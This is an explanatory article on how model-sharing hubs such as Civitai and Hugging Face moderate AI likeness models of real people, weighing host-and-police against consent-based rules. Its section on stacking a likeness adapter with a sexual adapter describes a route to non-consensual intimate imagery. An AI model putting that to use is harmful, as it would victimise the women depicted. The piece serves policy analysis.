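# How model-sharing sites moderate AI models of real people

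## How a model of a real person is made and shared

A model-sharing hub is a website where users publish AI model files for other people to download or run. Most of these files do things unrelated to real people, such as producing anime characters, imitating a painting technique or correcting badly drawn hands. By early 2025, though, hubs also held tens of thousands of likeness models, which are files that each reproduce one identifiable real person, usually a woman who had not agreed to it. The main worry is that people use them to produce non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), which means sexual or nude images, including synthetic ones, of a real person that someone makes or shares without that person's consent.

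Three hubs come up repeatedly in the dispute over how to moderate models of real people. One is Civitai, which opened in November 2022 and specialises in image generation. Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, counted 231,252 models and 40.6 million user-generated images there in January 2025. Civitai has since banned models of real people, as 404 Media reported in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, but it is still expanding its other services. Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* for November 2026 list new models for its image generator and new engines for its model-training tool.

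Hugging Face is a much larger site where universities, companies and individual researchers publish AI models of every sort. In July 2026 it hosted over 2.9 million models and 1.5 million Spaces, according to *Unmoderated by Design*, a study by Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) for the research group AI Forensics. A Space is a small application that runs a model in the browser.

Tensor.Art, like Civitai, lets users both create images and share models. According to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*, the site has restricted pornographic models and models of celebrities, and said the restrictions were temporary and due to pressure from payment companies.

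### Base models, fine-tunes and adapters

Image generators such as Stable Diffusion (2022) and Flux (Black Forest Labs, August 2024) turn a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. Their developers published the weights, the billions of numbers that determine which picture a prompt produces. Anyone can therefore modify these models and run them on their own computer, where the developer can't monitor their use. A general-purpose model that other people modify is called a base model.

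People usually modify a base model by training it further on a small set of chosen examples, which produces a fine-tune. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants better pictures of livestock and continues the training on images of cows. The same procedure produces a likeness model if the images are photographs of one woman.

A fine-tune can be a checkpoint, which is a complete set of weights that runs on its own, or an adapter, which is a small file of extra weights that works only when loaded on top of a compatible checkpoint. Wagner and Cetinic counted 9,948 checkpoints and 221,304 adapters on Civitai, so a typical model there cannot generate a picture by itself.

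Most adapters of real people come from a method named low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, devised at Microsoft for language models. A neural network keeps most of its weights in matrices, which are large grids of numbers. Full fine-tuning can alter every number in every grid. Hu and colleagues supposed that the change a new task requires has a much simpler structure than the grid itself, and they wrote it as the product of two thin matrices:

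W' = W + (α/r)BA

Here W is a matrix of the base model, with d rows and k columns. B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, so their product BA has the same shape as W and can be added to it. The rank r is a small whole number that limits how complicated the change to W can be, and the constant α scales that change. The modified model uses W' in place of W. B starts as all zeros, so the model at first behaves exactly like the base model. Training adjusts only A and B.

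In *Demystifying Flux Architecture*, Greenberg (2025) worked out from the source code that Flux represents each token, a small piece of text or image, by 3,072 numbers. A square matrix of that width holds 3,072 × 3,072 = 9,437,184 numbers. A rank-16 adapter for the same matrix needs 3,072 × 16 = 49,152 numbers for each of B and A, or 98,304 in total, which is about 1% of the original.

The survey *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026) likewise gives 1% to 2% of the whole model as a common size for an adapter. An adapter can be far smaller: in Hugging Face's *(LoRA) Fine-Tuning FLUX.1-dev on Consumer Hardware* (2025), the engineers used rank 4 and adapted only some of the matrices in Flux, training 4,669,440 numbers out of 11.9 billion (0.04%).

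File size falls accordingly. When Hu and colleagues adapted the language model GPT-3, the file for each new version shrank from 350 GB to 35 MB. A hundred customised versions took up about 354 GB, compared with 35,000 GB for a hundred full copies. For a recent image model, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 Klein Training* gives a typical adapter size of 10 to 200 MB and lists "easy to share and combine" among the advantages. A file of that size fits easily on a phone, and anyone who has it can post it to another site in minutes. Copies can therefore survive a takedown (the removal of a hosted item after a report, a legal notice or the hub's own review), which deletes only the hub's copy.

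### What it costs to train one

The best-known figures for the resources needed to make a likeness model come from Hawkins and colleagues, who reported in early 2025 that it could take as few as 20 images, 24 GB of video memory (the memory on a graphics card) and 15 minutes. They took these figures from public guides and uploaders' descriptions of their own models, and did not train a model themselves. The image count has decent support, since guidance on Civitai suggested 20 to 30 pictures for a Flux adapter, although uploaders of some of the most popular models reported using around 200. The 15-minute figure has weaker support because it comes from the advertised running time in a video tutorial. All three figures are best read as the low end of what hobbyists reported.

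Memory requirements have clearly fallen since then. In June 2025 Hugging Face compressed the base Flux model and trained an adapter on the style of the painter Alphonse Mucha, using about 9 GB of memory at peak. Standard adapter training on the same machine took 26 GB, and the engineers estimated that a full fine-tune would take about 120 GB. A year later, Black Forest Labs' *Can I run or fine-tune FLUX.2 [klein] locally?* listed a 12 GB consumer card as the requirement for the smaller version of the company's newer model.

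Making a model now costs very little. One 2026 starter guide, *FLUX.2 [klein] 4B*, budgets about 20 images, half an hour and $0.50 of rented computing for a full run.

Hugging Face's training run took 41 minutes and Black Forest Labs quotes one to three hours, both longer than the 15 minutes in the video. Training may now need fewer images. NVIDIA's *Train a concept LoRA on FLUX.2 Klein with AI Toolkit* suggests 5 to 10 per concept, but its sample concepts are a toy and a piece of hardware, and a convincing human face could well need more.

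Two newer techniques could make these figures matter less. *Qwen-Image-i2L*, a model from December 2025, generates adapter weights directly from a few images. People can use the weights as they are or as a starting point for ordinary training. Its published demonstrations cover styles and objects such as a teddy bear. Image-editing models need no adapter because they start from a single photograph. Bouchaud and Semenzin tested nine models behind the highest-ranked image-editing Spaces on Hugging Face, using an AI-generated picture of a person, and seven returned an undressed version after one plain request.

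Someone who wants a single abusive image of a person no longer needs to train a model, which is an important limit on what a hub can achieve by moderating likeness models. These models remain useful to the people who make them because they keep a person's features consistent across many scenes and poses.

### Why a harmless-looking adapter can contribute to a sexual image

An adapter is a quantity that the software adds to the base model's weights. Nothing stops a user from adding two:

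W' = W + w₁ΔW₁ + w₂ΔW₂

Each ΔW is the change that one adapter makes, written as (α/r)BA in the earlier formula, and the weights w₁ and w₂ set how strongly each change counts. *ZipLoRA* (2023) describes such a weighted sum as the most common way to combine adapters. The adapters need not come from the same person or have been planned together. *NP-LoRA* (2025), for instance, merges two separately trained adapters, one for a subject's identity and one for a visual style, without retraining.

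The results are not always good, because two changes to the same matrix can interfere with each other. Both papers describe merging methods meant to preserve the subject and the style better than plain addition does. Plain addition is often good enough for casual use, and the standard software for running these models can load several adapters at once.

The papers' examples are harmless, but the same arithmetic works for any content. Suppose one user publishes an adapter of an actress, trained on red-carpet photographs and advertised with pictures of her fully dressed. Another user publishes an adapter for sexual content that depicts no particular person. A hub that forbids sexual images of real people might find nothing wrong with either file. A third user downloads both, loads them together at home and produces NCII.

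Wagner and Cetinic found several sexual adapters among the thirty most downloaded adapters on Civitai in January 2025. A sexual adapter may not even be necessary, because the underlying checkpoint can supply the sexual content. When they gave the ten most popular checkpoints the one-word prompt "woman", the pictures were mostly nudes, while "man" often produced someone in professional dress. The test was small and used fixed settings, but it suggests that an adapter of a real woman, used with one of these checkpoints, could produce nude images even if its maker never trained it to.

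Someone who inspects a likeness model on its own, however carefully, cannot tell whether it will be used to make a sexual image. But the fact that a model can be used this way is no evidence that its uploader intended it, or that most people who download the model use it that way. Much of the disagreement over the policies of model-sharing sites is about which of these two points should carry more weight.

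### What a hub adds to the file

A person could share an adapter by email. What a hub adds is an audience and, often, the machinery to run the file.

Each model on Civitai has its own page, with a name, a description, the base model it works with, sample images and tags that the uploader chooses. Visitors find models through search and tags, and can see each model's download and upvote counts. Many sample images come with the prompt and settings used to make them, which newcomers can use as a starting point. Wagner and Cetinic suspect that uploaders add popular tags to gain exposure, though Civitai does not disclose how tags affect a model's visibility.

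Civitai also has a currency called Buzz. Users spend it to generate images on the site, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*, and can give it to model makers as tips. When Hawkins and colleagues studied the site, $5 bought 5,000 Buzz. Models tagged "Celebrity" had collected almost 1.5 million Buzz in tips, or roughly $1,500, an average of about fifty cents for each of their 2,804 uploaders. Tips can hardly have been the reason people made these models. Recognition may have mattered more, since Civitai ran a leaderboard for the creators of celebrity models.

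An on-site generator is a hub's own service that runs the hosted models and returns the images. Users do not need a graphics card and do not have to install software or download anything. Spaces do a similar job on Hugging Face, but users write the applications and Hugging Face supplies the infrastructure.

### File, page and generation

A hub can moderate the model file, the page that advertises it, or the images that its own servers generate. People who argue about "moderating models" often mean only one of these, and a rule about one may not affect the other two.

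A hub can moderate the file by refusing it at upload or deleting it later, and only this stops new downloads from the hub. An adapter consists of numbers, and a reviewer cannot see a face in them, so the hub must either run the model or rely on other clues. Some files contain text left over from training, such as the captions of the training pictures. Wagner and Cetinic found enough of this text in about 11,000 of the 40,000 most downloaded models on Civitai to work out which captioning system the maker had used.

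A model's page is far easier to check than the model itself, because anyone can see the names, tags and sample images. Civitai sorts images into five levels, from suitable for all ages to the most explicit, using Amazon's image-recognition service, open-source classifiers and human reviewers. But an uploader can satisfy a rule about the page without changing the model. Hawkins and colleagues found this gap in Civitai's policy before the ban. The policy prohibited showing real people in any "mature or suggestive context", yet a likeness model with non-suggestive sample images did not strictly break it. Some of these models still had tags such as "nsfw" (not safe for work), and one was described as trained on explicit pictures.

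A hub has the most information at generation, when its servers receive the prompt, load the adapters and produce the picture. It could then block the pairing of a likeness model with a sexual adapter, which inspecting either file alone would miss. In June 2026 Bouchaud and Semenzin collected the most-liked Hugging Face Spaces across 14 generative tasks, up to 100 for each, and had a language model review the source code of those that output images or video. The code showed a check on the output in only 3% of these Spaces, and a check on the user's prompt or picture in none. The review covered only the Spaces' own code, so it would not have detected a filter that Hugging Face applied elsewhere in its systems.

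All such checks apply only on the hub's own servers. Someone who has downloaded a likeness model can run it on their own computer with any compatible checkpoint and any other adapter, and the hub has no access to the prompts or images.

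## The view that hubs should host these models and police their use

Until May 2025, Civitai held that it could host models of real people as long as nobody used the site to depict them sexually. Hugging Face had stricter written rules, but it too seems to have left most models of real people online until someone complained. The case for this approach comes from the companies' policies, their remarks to reporters and their users' arguments, and it is stronger than the companies' enforcement record suggests.

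The case for hosting likeness models begins with their lawful uses. People can train one on their own photographs to make self-portraits, and an actor can license one to a studio. Fans make pictures of performers they admire, and satirists have long put politicians in invented scenes, usually without permission. A ban on all models of real people would stop these uses along with the abuse.

On this view, the wrong occurs when somebody makes or shares a sexual picture of a person who has not agreed to it, so hubs should police that conduct. The law in the United States and the United Kingdom drew about the same line in July 2025, when Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* appeared. Sharing non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) was illegal in both countries, but neither had explicitly banned distributing the tools that make it. *Moderating model marketplaces*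 (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) recounts a 2022 discussion in which a Hugging Face user made the same point, objecting that "A model is a tool" after the company blocked a language model that a researcher had trained on posts from a message board notorious for hate speech.

Another argument for this view is the number of models a hub would have to judge. Hugging Face hosts more than 3 million, and Gorwa and Veale describe three ways to judge one. A hub can go by the purpose the uploader gives in the title and description, which takes little work. It can wait for evidence that people are misusing the model, which means watching for misuse elsewhere on the internet. Or it can estimate how people are likely to use the model, which takes expertise and foresight. Civitai reportedly had fewer than ten employees when they wrote, and Hugging Face has said that filtering across its whole platform is not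 feasible. If that is right, a hub that hosts by default and acts on signs of abuse will at least make fewer mistakes against lawful users, and its few moderators can spend their time on models where there is some evidence of harm.

### Civitai's rules before the ban

At first Civitai had almost no moderation. Its staff told users on Reddit that they had copied the terms of service from a standard hosting contract and that "none of us are lawyers." In January 2023 users were still advising the company to publish a privacy policy and a form for copyright complaints. In those early months, when an artist objected to a model that imitated his style, Civitai staff emailed him to announce a contest for the best imitation. The dispute concerned style rather than a person's likeness, but the response would have discouraged anyone who hoped to get a model removed by asking.

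Civitai followed with detailed rules in mid-2023. They allowed models of real people but banned images that showed those people in a sexual or suggestive way. Civitai specified which clothing, poses and body parts it meant, and gave a "conservative high school dress code" as the standard for dress. Anyone who found a model of themselves on the site could ask Civitai to remove it. According to Hawkins and colleagues, the company also wrote that "everyone has the right to their own likeness" and that it did not condone depicting people in ways they had not explicitly agreed to. Taken literally, that principle would have excluded most of the likeness models on the site, but Civitai applied a much narrower rule.

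To enforce its policy, Civitai asked uploaders to mark any model that represented a real person. A human moderator reviewed new images from the marked models before the images appeared on the site. In November 2023 Civitai extended its content rules to images users made with its on-site generator, apparently whether or not they posted them. It also began to block nude images of certain celebrities after a press investigation, according to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*.

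These measures had some effect. Gorwa and Veale found Civitai's forum full of complaints about removed models and images, and one user described spending an hour downloading celebrity models in case they disappeared. But the human review depended on the uploader's own label, which an uploader with bad intentions had an incentive to omit. It also depended on moderators recognising the person shown. In a proposal titled *Facial Recognition* on Civitai's feedback board, one user wrote that forbidden images of real people appeared often, and that moderators might dismiss a report if they did not recognise the person. This is one user's impression, but it is plausible that moderators would dismiss such reports, which would mean that the rule protected famous people better than people who were not well known.

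Civitai made removal on request less useful in April 2024, when it announced a private storage service called Vault. It promoted Vault as a way for users to keep access to saved models even after Civitai deleted them. If a woman got a model of herself removed, the public page would come down, but saved copies would apparently stay on the company's own servers.

By spring 2025 Civitai was retreating from its earlier position. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reported that the site had stopped users from earning money on content that showed real people and had made that content harder to find. Shortly afterwards, Civitai banned models of real people.

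### Paying for a model of a named person

The argument for hosting relies on seeing the hub as a place where other people leave files, a description that has fit Civitai less well since it introduced bounties in autumn 2023. A user could post a request with a description and example pictures, offer a reward in Buzz and choose a winner from the entries. Many early bounties were for models of celebrities and influencers, almost all of them women. 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* also described at least one for someone with no significant public presence online.

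The case of private people matters because the usual defences of these models, fan art and political satire, do not apply to someone the public has never heard of. Hany Farid, an image forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, had already warned in 404 Media's *Inside the AI Porn Marketplace Where Everything and Everyone Is for Sale* that the threat now extended to "anyone with even a modest digital footprint." Removal on request does little for private people because they first have to discover that the model or bounty exists. An Instagram influencer who did learn of a bounty for her likeness told 404 Media that she did not know what she could do about it.

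For *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026) collected 4,847 bounties from October 2023 to January 2025. They used a language model to pick out likely requests involving real people, and one of the three researchers checked each by hand. That left 323 bounties, of which 289 were for women and 31 for men.

Only 24 of the 323 bounties were openly sexual, which gives some support to the case for hosting. The true figure may be higher, because the language model rejected the most explicit pictures and the team had to search those bounties by title and description alone. Bounties that weren't openly sexual could also lead to sexual use, since about 62% of all bounties on the site were for a LoRA, a reusable adapter that the buyer could later combine with a sexual one.

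Self-portraits appear to have made up a tiny part of this market. Across 323 bounties, three requesters said they wanted a model of themselves. A fourth said the pictures showed his wife, but only after other users had questioned the ethics of the request. Civitai had no procedure for checking these four claims of consent. The low number does not show how many of the other requests were abusive, because fans and satirists would not normally have asked for consent.

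Civitai placed a notice on many of these bounties, telling entrants that only work-safe images and non-commercial use were acceptable and giving the person concerned, or a legal representative, a way to request removal. Ghosh and colleagues found the notice on 86% of the non-sexual bounties for real people and 58% of the sexual ones. The second percentage is based on only 24 cases, but ten openly sexual requests for real people carried no warning, which is a poor result for a company that had banned such images.

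In August 2024 Civitai prohibited bounties for models of real people. Requests continued, and some were still on the site when Ghosh and colleagues wrote up their results. This failure is harder to excuse than a failure to inspect model files, because a bounty is a short public text that often includes the person's name and photographs, and there were only a few thousand bounties in total.

### Hugging Face's consent rule

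Hugging Face's first terms of service, published in 2021, contained almost nothing about what users could upload, though the company reserved the right to remove anything that concerned it. A much fuller policy in June 2023 banned sexual content made without the explicit consent of the people shown and, far more broadly, "content published without the explicit consent of the people represented." Under that clause, even a model that generates only fully clothed images of an actor would need the actor's permission.

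Hugging Face presented this as a matter of principle. Its *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) has a section headed "Consent as a Core Value", which connects consent to people's rights over their image and privacy. But the announcement also says the company would encourage users and model makers to settle their conflicts, "intervening only when necessary." According to its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*, the company would consider where a model came from, how its developers handled it and how people had used it. It had also added a button for users to flag models that broke the guidelines.

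The wording has since changed. The current policy is dated April 10, 2025, and ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a page from a service that tracks companies' terms, reproduces its main prohibitions. The section on harmful content bans sexual content "created without explicit consent". The section on privacy bans content that violates a third party's privacy, such as by publishing a home or email address. Neither section repeats the broader clause of 2023, so under these two sections a non-sexual likeness model is forbidden only if it violates privacy, which is debatable for a public figure. The change brought Hugging Face closer to Civitai's old rule, which Civitai dropped about a month later.

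Hugging Face can remove or disable a model and suspend or close the uploader's account. ConductAtlas also lists a duty, apparently for Australian users, to take precautions before uploading anything against the risk that others could use it to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. The duty does not cover sexual images of adults, so for those the company relies mainly on what it or its users notice after upload.

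Nvidia's planned purchase of Hugging Face has not changed any of this so far. Nvidia announced the $12.93 billion deal on September 3, 2026 (Taha, 2026, *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face in $12.93 billion deal*), and the companies expect to complete it in the first half of 2027 (The Energy Mag, *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face*). In its announcement, Nvidia promised to keep the site open to every model builder and did not mention the content rules. ConductAtlas had recorded no change to the policy as of its October 21 capture.

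### What happens when someone reports a model

A reporting system can work only if reports lead to removals. In July 2025, after users had re-uploaded many of Civitai's banned models to Hugging Face, Transformer found dozens there whose file names openly advertised pornographic images of female celebrities. These broke even the narrower version of the policy. A Hugging Face spokesperson responded that the team was always working to identify such content and invited people to report it. Transformer had sent the company links to every model it had reviewed. Hugging Face removed some, left others online and did not ban the accounts that had uploaded them in bulk.

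This case was about as easy to moderate as any, because the file names were explicit, the rule was clear and a journalist had supplied the links. The difficulty of judging 3 million files does not explain why the company left up models from a short list of reported ones. Its executives had written earlier, in a magazine article condemning sexual deepfakes, that "responsibility lies with society as a whole." That may be true, but only Hugging Face can delete files from its servers.

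The company's enforcement looks similarly uneven in cybersecurity. In October 2026 it took down a language model that its maker had marketed for cyberattacks, but left up several similar models, including others by the same maker. It did not answer when Stokel-Walker asked why (*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, 2026).

Hawkins and colleagues compared the two hubs at the end of 2024, when Hugging Face still had its broad consent clause. Hugging Face had the stricter rules but seemed to enforce them only after complaints. Civitai's looser rules restricted what visitors saw on a model's page but not the model itself. Among the more popular Stable Diffusion and Flux models, the team identified 197 likeness models on Hugging Face, about 4% of those it checked there, and 1,884 on Civitai, about 18%. None of the descriptions they examined on Hugging Face mentioned consent, so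 nearly all 197 probably broke the site's rules.

The stricter wording may not be the reason for the lower share, because the two sites attract different users and the team applied a different download threshold to each.

Most awkwardly for the hubs, Hawkins and colleagues found no models on Civitai designed to produce photorealistic depictions of minors, which the site strictly prohibited. The company reported that it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material, and that it removed between five and ten models a month. So a small hub could police files at upload when it treated the matter as urgent. A defender can reply that this category is easier because moderators do not have to tell lawful models from abusive ones, whereas with an adult they would need to know whether the person had agreed. That difference is real, but the argument does not apply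 to a model whose maker openly advertises it for pornography.

### The Xi and Biden voice models

Models of politicians' voices are a useful test of whether a site moderates consistently, because they raise the question of parody but not of sex. In 2023 Hugging Face removed models that let users generate audio of the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, singing. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reported that a co-founder gave two reasons for one of the removals. He said that making the model for "political purposes" broke the licence of separate software it relied on, and that impersonating someone without consent broke Hugging Face's own terms. But the site continued to host models that did essentially the same with the voice of Joe Biden, then the US president.

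The licence was for a tool that converted singing voices, and it barred religious, political and illegal activities. Its terms could in principle justify treating the two cases differently, if the Biden models relied on other software. Consent is not a difference between them, since there is no sign that Biden had agreed either. Hugging Face could defensibly have removed both sets of models for lack of consent or kept both as satire.

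Hugging Face may have removed the Xi models and kept Biden's because it received complaints only about Xi's. A request dated August 22, 2023 supports this explanation for one of the removals. Hugging Face first published the request with parts blacked out. After press coverage of Gorwa and Veale's research, it restored some of the text and attributed the request to the rights holder. The company published no request for another model, whose name referred to Winnie-the-Pooh, a mocking nickname for Xi. It is unclear whether Chinese officials were involved. In 2021, the code-sharing site GitHub received similar demands from China about software that imitated Xi's speech, and it apparently declined to remove the software worldwide.

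A policy of hosting by default is supposed to protect uses such as satire of a head of state, and here Hugging Face failed to protect it. If complaints were the cause, the episode also illustrates how waiting for complaints favors a president's defenders, who are well placed to find a model and object to it, over a woman who does not know that a model of her exists.

### The gap between page and file

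The main objection to this approach is that it regulates how models are presented but not what they can produce. A model could satisfy Civitai's rule with modest sample pictures, whatever else it could generate. 404 Media reported in August 2023 that the site hosted likeness models alongside the pornographic models that users combined them with. Its reporters saw the results on Civitai, on the site's chat server and elsewhere. Civitai extended its rules to its on-site generator a few months later, but this did not affect downloaded files.

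The hubs' best reply is that the way a model is presented reveals a good deal about what it is for, and moderators can look beyond the sample pictures. Under GitHub's *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* policy, staff examine a project "in context", which includes how its makers configure and market it, what its documentation contains, which outside sites it links to and what help the makers give users. A hub that worked this way could keep a satirist's model of a president and remove one with pornographic tags, even if all its sample pictures were innocent. It would have had ample grounds to remove the models that Transformer reported. It could also close the accounts of people who upload such models in bulk, as Hawkins and colleagues recommend.

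This policy is reasonable and clearly better than what either hub practised, but it still needs staff to carry it out. GitHub removed copies of DeepNude, an application that undressed women in photographs, in 2019, and Gorwa and Veale found several copies on the site four years later. Uploaders also adapt, and some already used coded names to hide whom or what a model depicted. Hawkins and colleagues suspect that others concealed a sexual purpose to comply with the rules.

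The hardest case for the reply is therefore a model of a private woman, posted on a tidy page with a neutral description and no tags. The context gives a moderator no reason to remove it, and the hub cannot see what people do with it at home. Hugging Face faced a similar problem in 2022 with the hate-speech model. Its chief executive was at first willing to keep the model online if the maker added warnings and switched off the features that made it easy for lay people to use. The staff eventually blocked it because they could find no licence or access control that would confine it to research. They concluded, in that instance, that a hub that cannot police the use of a model has to decide whether to host it at all.

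## The view that hubs should refuse models of people who have not consented

Hugging Face came to that conclusion about one language model. Applied to likeness models in general, the same reasoning gives a simple rule: a hub should refuse any model of a real person unless the uploader can show that the person agreed to it. The argument for the rule goes roughly like this:

1. The person whom a likeness model reproduces did not agree to it.
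2. One such model can produce an unlimited number of images of her.
3. After people download the model, nobody can supervise what they do with it.
4. The hub is the last place where someone other than a user can see the file and stop it.
5. So the hub should refuse the model unless the uploader shows that she consented.

Hawkins and colleagues come closest to holding this view in full. They suggest that hubs could make uploaders state whether the person shown had consented, and could also require evidence before hosting the model. They also suggest banning bulk uploaders, one of whom had posted 975 models, and asking makers about their training data and safeguards. They make these suggestions in a few sentences near the end of an empirical paper and leave out the difficult part, which is what would count as evidence.

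Wagner and Cetinic use stronger language, calling the manipulation of someone's face or voice "a severe violation of that individual's dignity", but they ask hubs for less specific changes: clearer policies, better moderation and closer checks on the information attached to models. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of people who make and trade fake nudes on the forum 4chan, concludes that hubs should put more effort into preventing harmful models from being published than into deleting them afterwards.

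In July 2026 the talent agency CAA made a related demand of Meta, calling on it to protect people's likenesses better in its new image generator, Muse, according to *CAA Calls on Meta to Tighten Muse AI Likeness Protections* (Ray, 2026).

### Testing the premises

Almost nobody shown in these models seems to have consented. Hawkins and colleagues found no sign of consent in the roughly 2,000 models they examined closely, and few bounties on Civitai were for self-portraits. The lack of any mention of consent is weak evidence about a particular model, though, because uploaders who had permission may not have said so.

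A better objection is that cartoonists and fan artists do not usually ask public figures for permission either. Supporters of a consent rule can reply that the subject of a published drawing can look at it and decide whether she minds, whereas agreeing to a likeness model means agreeing to pictures that nobody has thought of yet. An actress's agreement to appear in a film is weak evidence that she would agree to that.

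A model can produce any number of pictures, which limits remedies that block one image at a time. Wagner and Cetinic mention StopNCII, a service that lets people turn an intimate image of themselves into a digital fingerprint, called a hash, which participating websites use to recognise and block the image. This works for existing pictures, but someone with a likeness model can make a new picture, with a new hash, in seconds. Stopping the model early would save victims and websites a lot of work tracking down pictures.

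But a likeness model's capacity to produce unlimited pictures, which base models share, does not show that abuse is widespread. The extent of abuse depends on how likely people are to make sexual images with a given likeness model, which Hawkins and colleagues could not measure because, for ethical reasons, they generated no images. The number of pictures is also a poor guide to harm, since one sent to a woman's employer may do more harm than a thousand fan portraits on somebody's hard disk. We can infer from the premise how bad the consequences of hosting a model can be, but very little about how often they occur.

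A hub almost certainly can't supervise how a model is used once it has been downloaded. It could instead keep likeness models on its own servers, let people use them only through its on-site generator, and delete a model if the person shown objected. Civitai already had some of the tools to do this. *From Regex to Real-Time* (2025), the company's account of its moderation, describes adapters called "semi-permeable membranes", which could prevent its generator from combining certain kinds of content. From March 2025, Civitai also scanned the generated images.

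This is the best objection to the whole argument, since generator-only hosting would keep much of the fan art and remove most of the unsupervised use. But Civitai admitted that its system at the start of 2025 was "clever but brittle", and that each new problem could take its engineers days to fix. Hugging Face, which exists largely to distribute files, would have to change far more than Civitai. The person shown would also still not have agreed, which matters to anyone who thinks, as Wagner and Cetinic apparently do, that copying her likeness is wrong in itself.

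A hub may lose control of a model once people have downloaded it. *From Celebrities to Anyone* examines an archive that keeps models after hubs have removed them. Of the models there, 99.6% had first appeared on Hugging Face or Civitai. The original hub had deleted 63% at least once, yet people could still download them through other links. A hub that wants to stop a model from spreading therefore has to act before the first download. Hubs can also be slow to answer complaints. According to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025), Hugging Face left some of the models that users had moved there from Civitai online for nearly five months despite several requests.

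The 99.6% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from an archive of models removed from hubs, which will naturally contain models from hubs. Hawkins and colleagues expect that many people train models and keep them to themselves or share them privately, without ever uploading them to a hub. Other models may move elsewhere when a hub bans them. Posts sharing such resources on 4chan rose briefly about two months after Civitai's ban, and *It Takes a Forum* (2026) suggests displacement as a possible explanation.

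People can still act after a model has been downloaded from the hub, since a picture made with it becomes visible if somebody posts it. The hub controls whether one person's model file becomes available for anyone to find.

Even if all four premises are true, they don't justify refusing models that would have done no harm. That needs a further reason. One possibility is that an unauthorised model wrongs the person it depicts, however people use it. Many readers will find that hard to accept for a model that produces only portraits of a film star in evening dress.

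A more persuasive reason is that wrongly hosting a model is harder to undo than wrongly refusing one. The maker of a harmless model that is refused loses an audience but can still use the file, whereas a hub that hosts a harmful model cannot recover the copies people have downloaded. Moderators usually can't tell which models are harmful, so it makes sense to ask the uploader, who at least knows whether he sought the person's consent. This reasoning is weaker where the public has a real interest in seeing someone depicted, as with politicians, or where the risk of abuse is small, as with a model of oneself.

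### What Civitai banned in May 2025

The rule Civitai announced on May 22, 2025 goes further than any of these proposals because it applies even when the person shown has consented. In its *Policy Update* (2025), Civitai said it was removing every model and image "based on a real human being". The removals applied "regardless of context or rating", even to the mildest content, rated PG and PG-13, and covered public figures, celebrities, influencers and private individuals. Uploaders kept access to their own material for a short period before it disappeared.

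Fan art of a film character also counted if the character had an actor's face. Civitai's example was Indiana Jones, played by Harrison Ford. Hawkins and colleagues had used much the same definition in their research, treating a model named after the television character Walter White as a model of the actor Bryan Cranston. Without this part of the rule, an uploader could keep a model of an actress online by renaming it after one of her roles.

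Civitai attributed the ban to the demands of payment partners and to new laws, not to a change of mind about consent. It wrote that it had "spoken at length about the value of likeness content". Wagner and Cetinic also noticed that the company had framed the change as compliance rather than an ethical judgement. The ban may not last, because a company that still values likeness models has reason to bring them back when it can, and Civitai told its users that it hoped to.

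### Hard cases

Civitai's rule is simpler to apply than a consent rule because a moderator only has to decide whether a model shows a real person, without finding out what that person agreed to. However, the hub also ends up refusing some models that hardly anyone would object to.

The clearest example is a woman who trains a model on her own photographs. Civitai's rule excludes her model because it depicts a real person, and the announcement made no exception for people who upload models of themselves. A consent rule would allow the model once the hub had confirmed that she was both the uploader and the person shown.

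Stock-photo sites deal with a similar problem with a model release, a form in which the person pictured authorises the use of the image. In a January 2025 thread that rninov started on Adobe's user forum, another member explained that contributors who submit pictures of themselves can sign the release as both model and creator. But a release is only a declaration, and a man who uploads an AI model of his former girlfriend could sign one in her name. A hub would need something harder to fake, such as a live video check that compares the uploader's face with the AI model's output.

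An adult performer might want to license her likeness, and a model of her could be a legitimate product. Civitai's rule bans such a model even if she has consented in writing. A consent rule would allow it, provided the permission really came from her. Her existing films don't count as permission, although uploaders may have treated them that way. Hawkins and colleagues found that 14 of the hundred most downloaded celebrity models on Civitai were of people who perform in sexual content.

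She may also change her mind. The April 2026 version of the *AI Likeness & Consent Policy* at memacta, a small service that trains models on photographs of real people, requires "documented, revocable, written consent" from any adult other than the user and limits use to what the consent covers. A service that keeps the model on its own servers can delete it when she withdraws consent, but a hub that offers downloads cannot recall the copies. Permission to publish a downloadable model is therefore permanent in practice and extends to whatever strangers choose to generate. A fair consent form would have to say so, and some performers willing to license particular scenes would presumably refuse to sign it.

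The dead cannot consent, so a consent rule needs someone to decide on their behalf. Civitai's announcement does not mention the dead, but its phrase "a real human being", read literally, would include Abraham Lincoln. 3DExport, a marketplace for 3D models, requires authorisation from the estate or rights holder where the law calls for it, under its *Real Person Likeness, Deepfake, and AI-Generated Content Policy*.

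In the United States, the relevant law is often the right of publicity, which *Explaining right of publicity* (Rijo, 2026) describes as control over the commercial use of one's name, image, voice and likeness. Thirty-five states recognised it by 2020, and state laws differ on whether it outlasts death. Relying on estates for consent could produce odd results. A film star's heirs might permit a model that she would have hated, while the parents of an unknown young woman who had died might have no commercial right to assert. It would be better to require the agreement of close relatives for anyone who died recently and to exempt historical figures.

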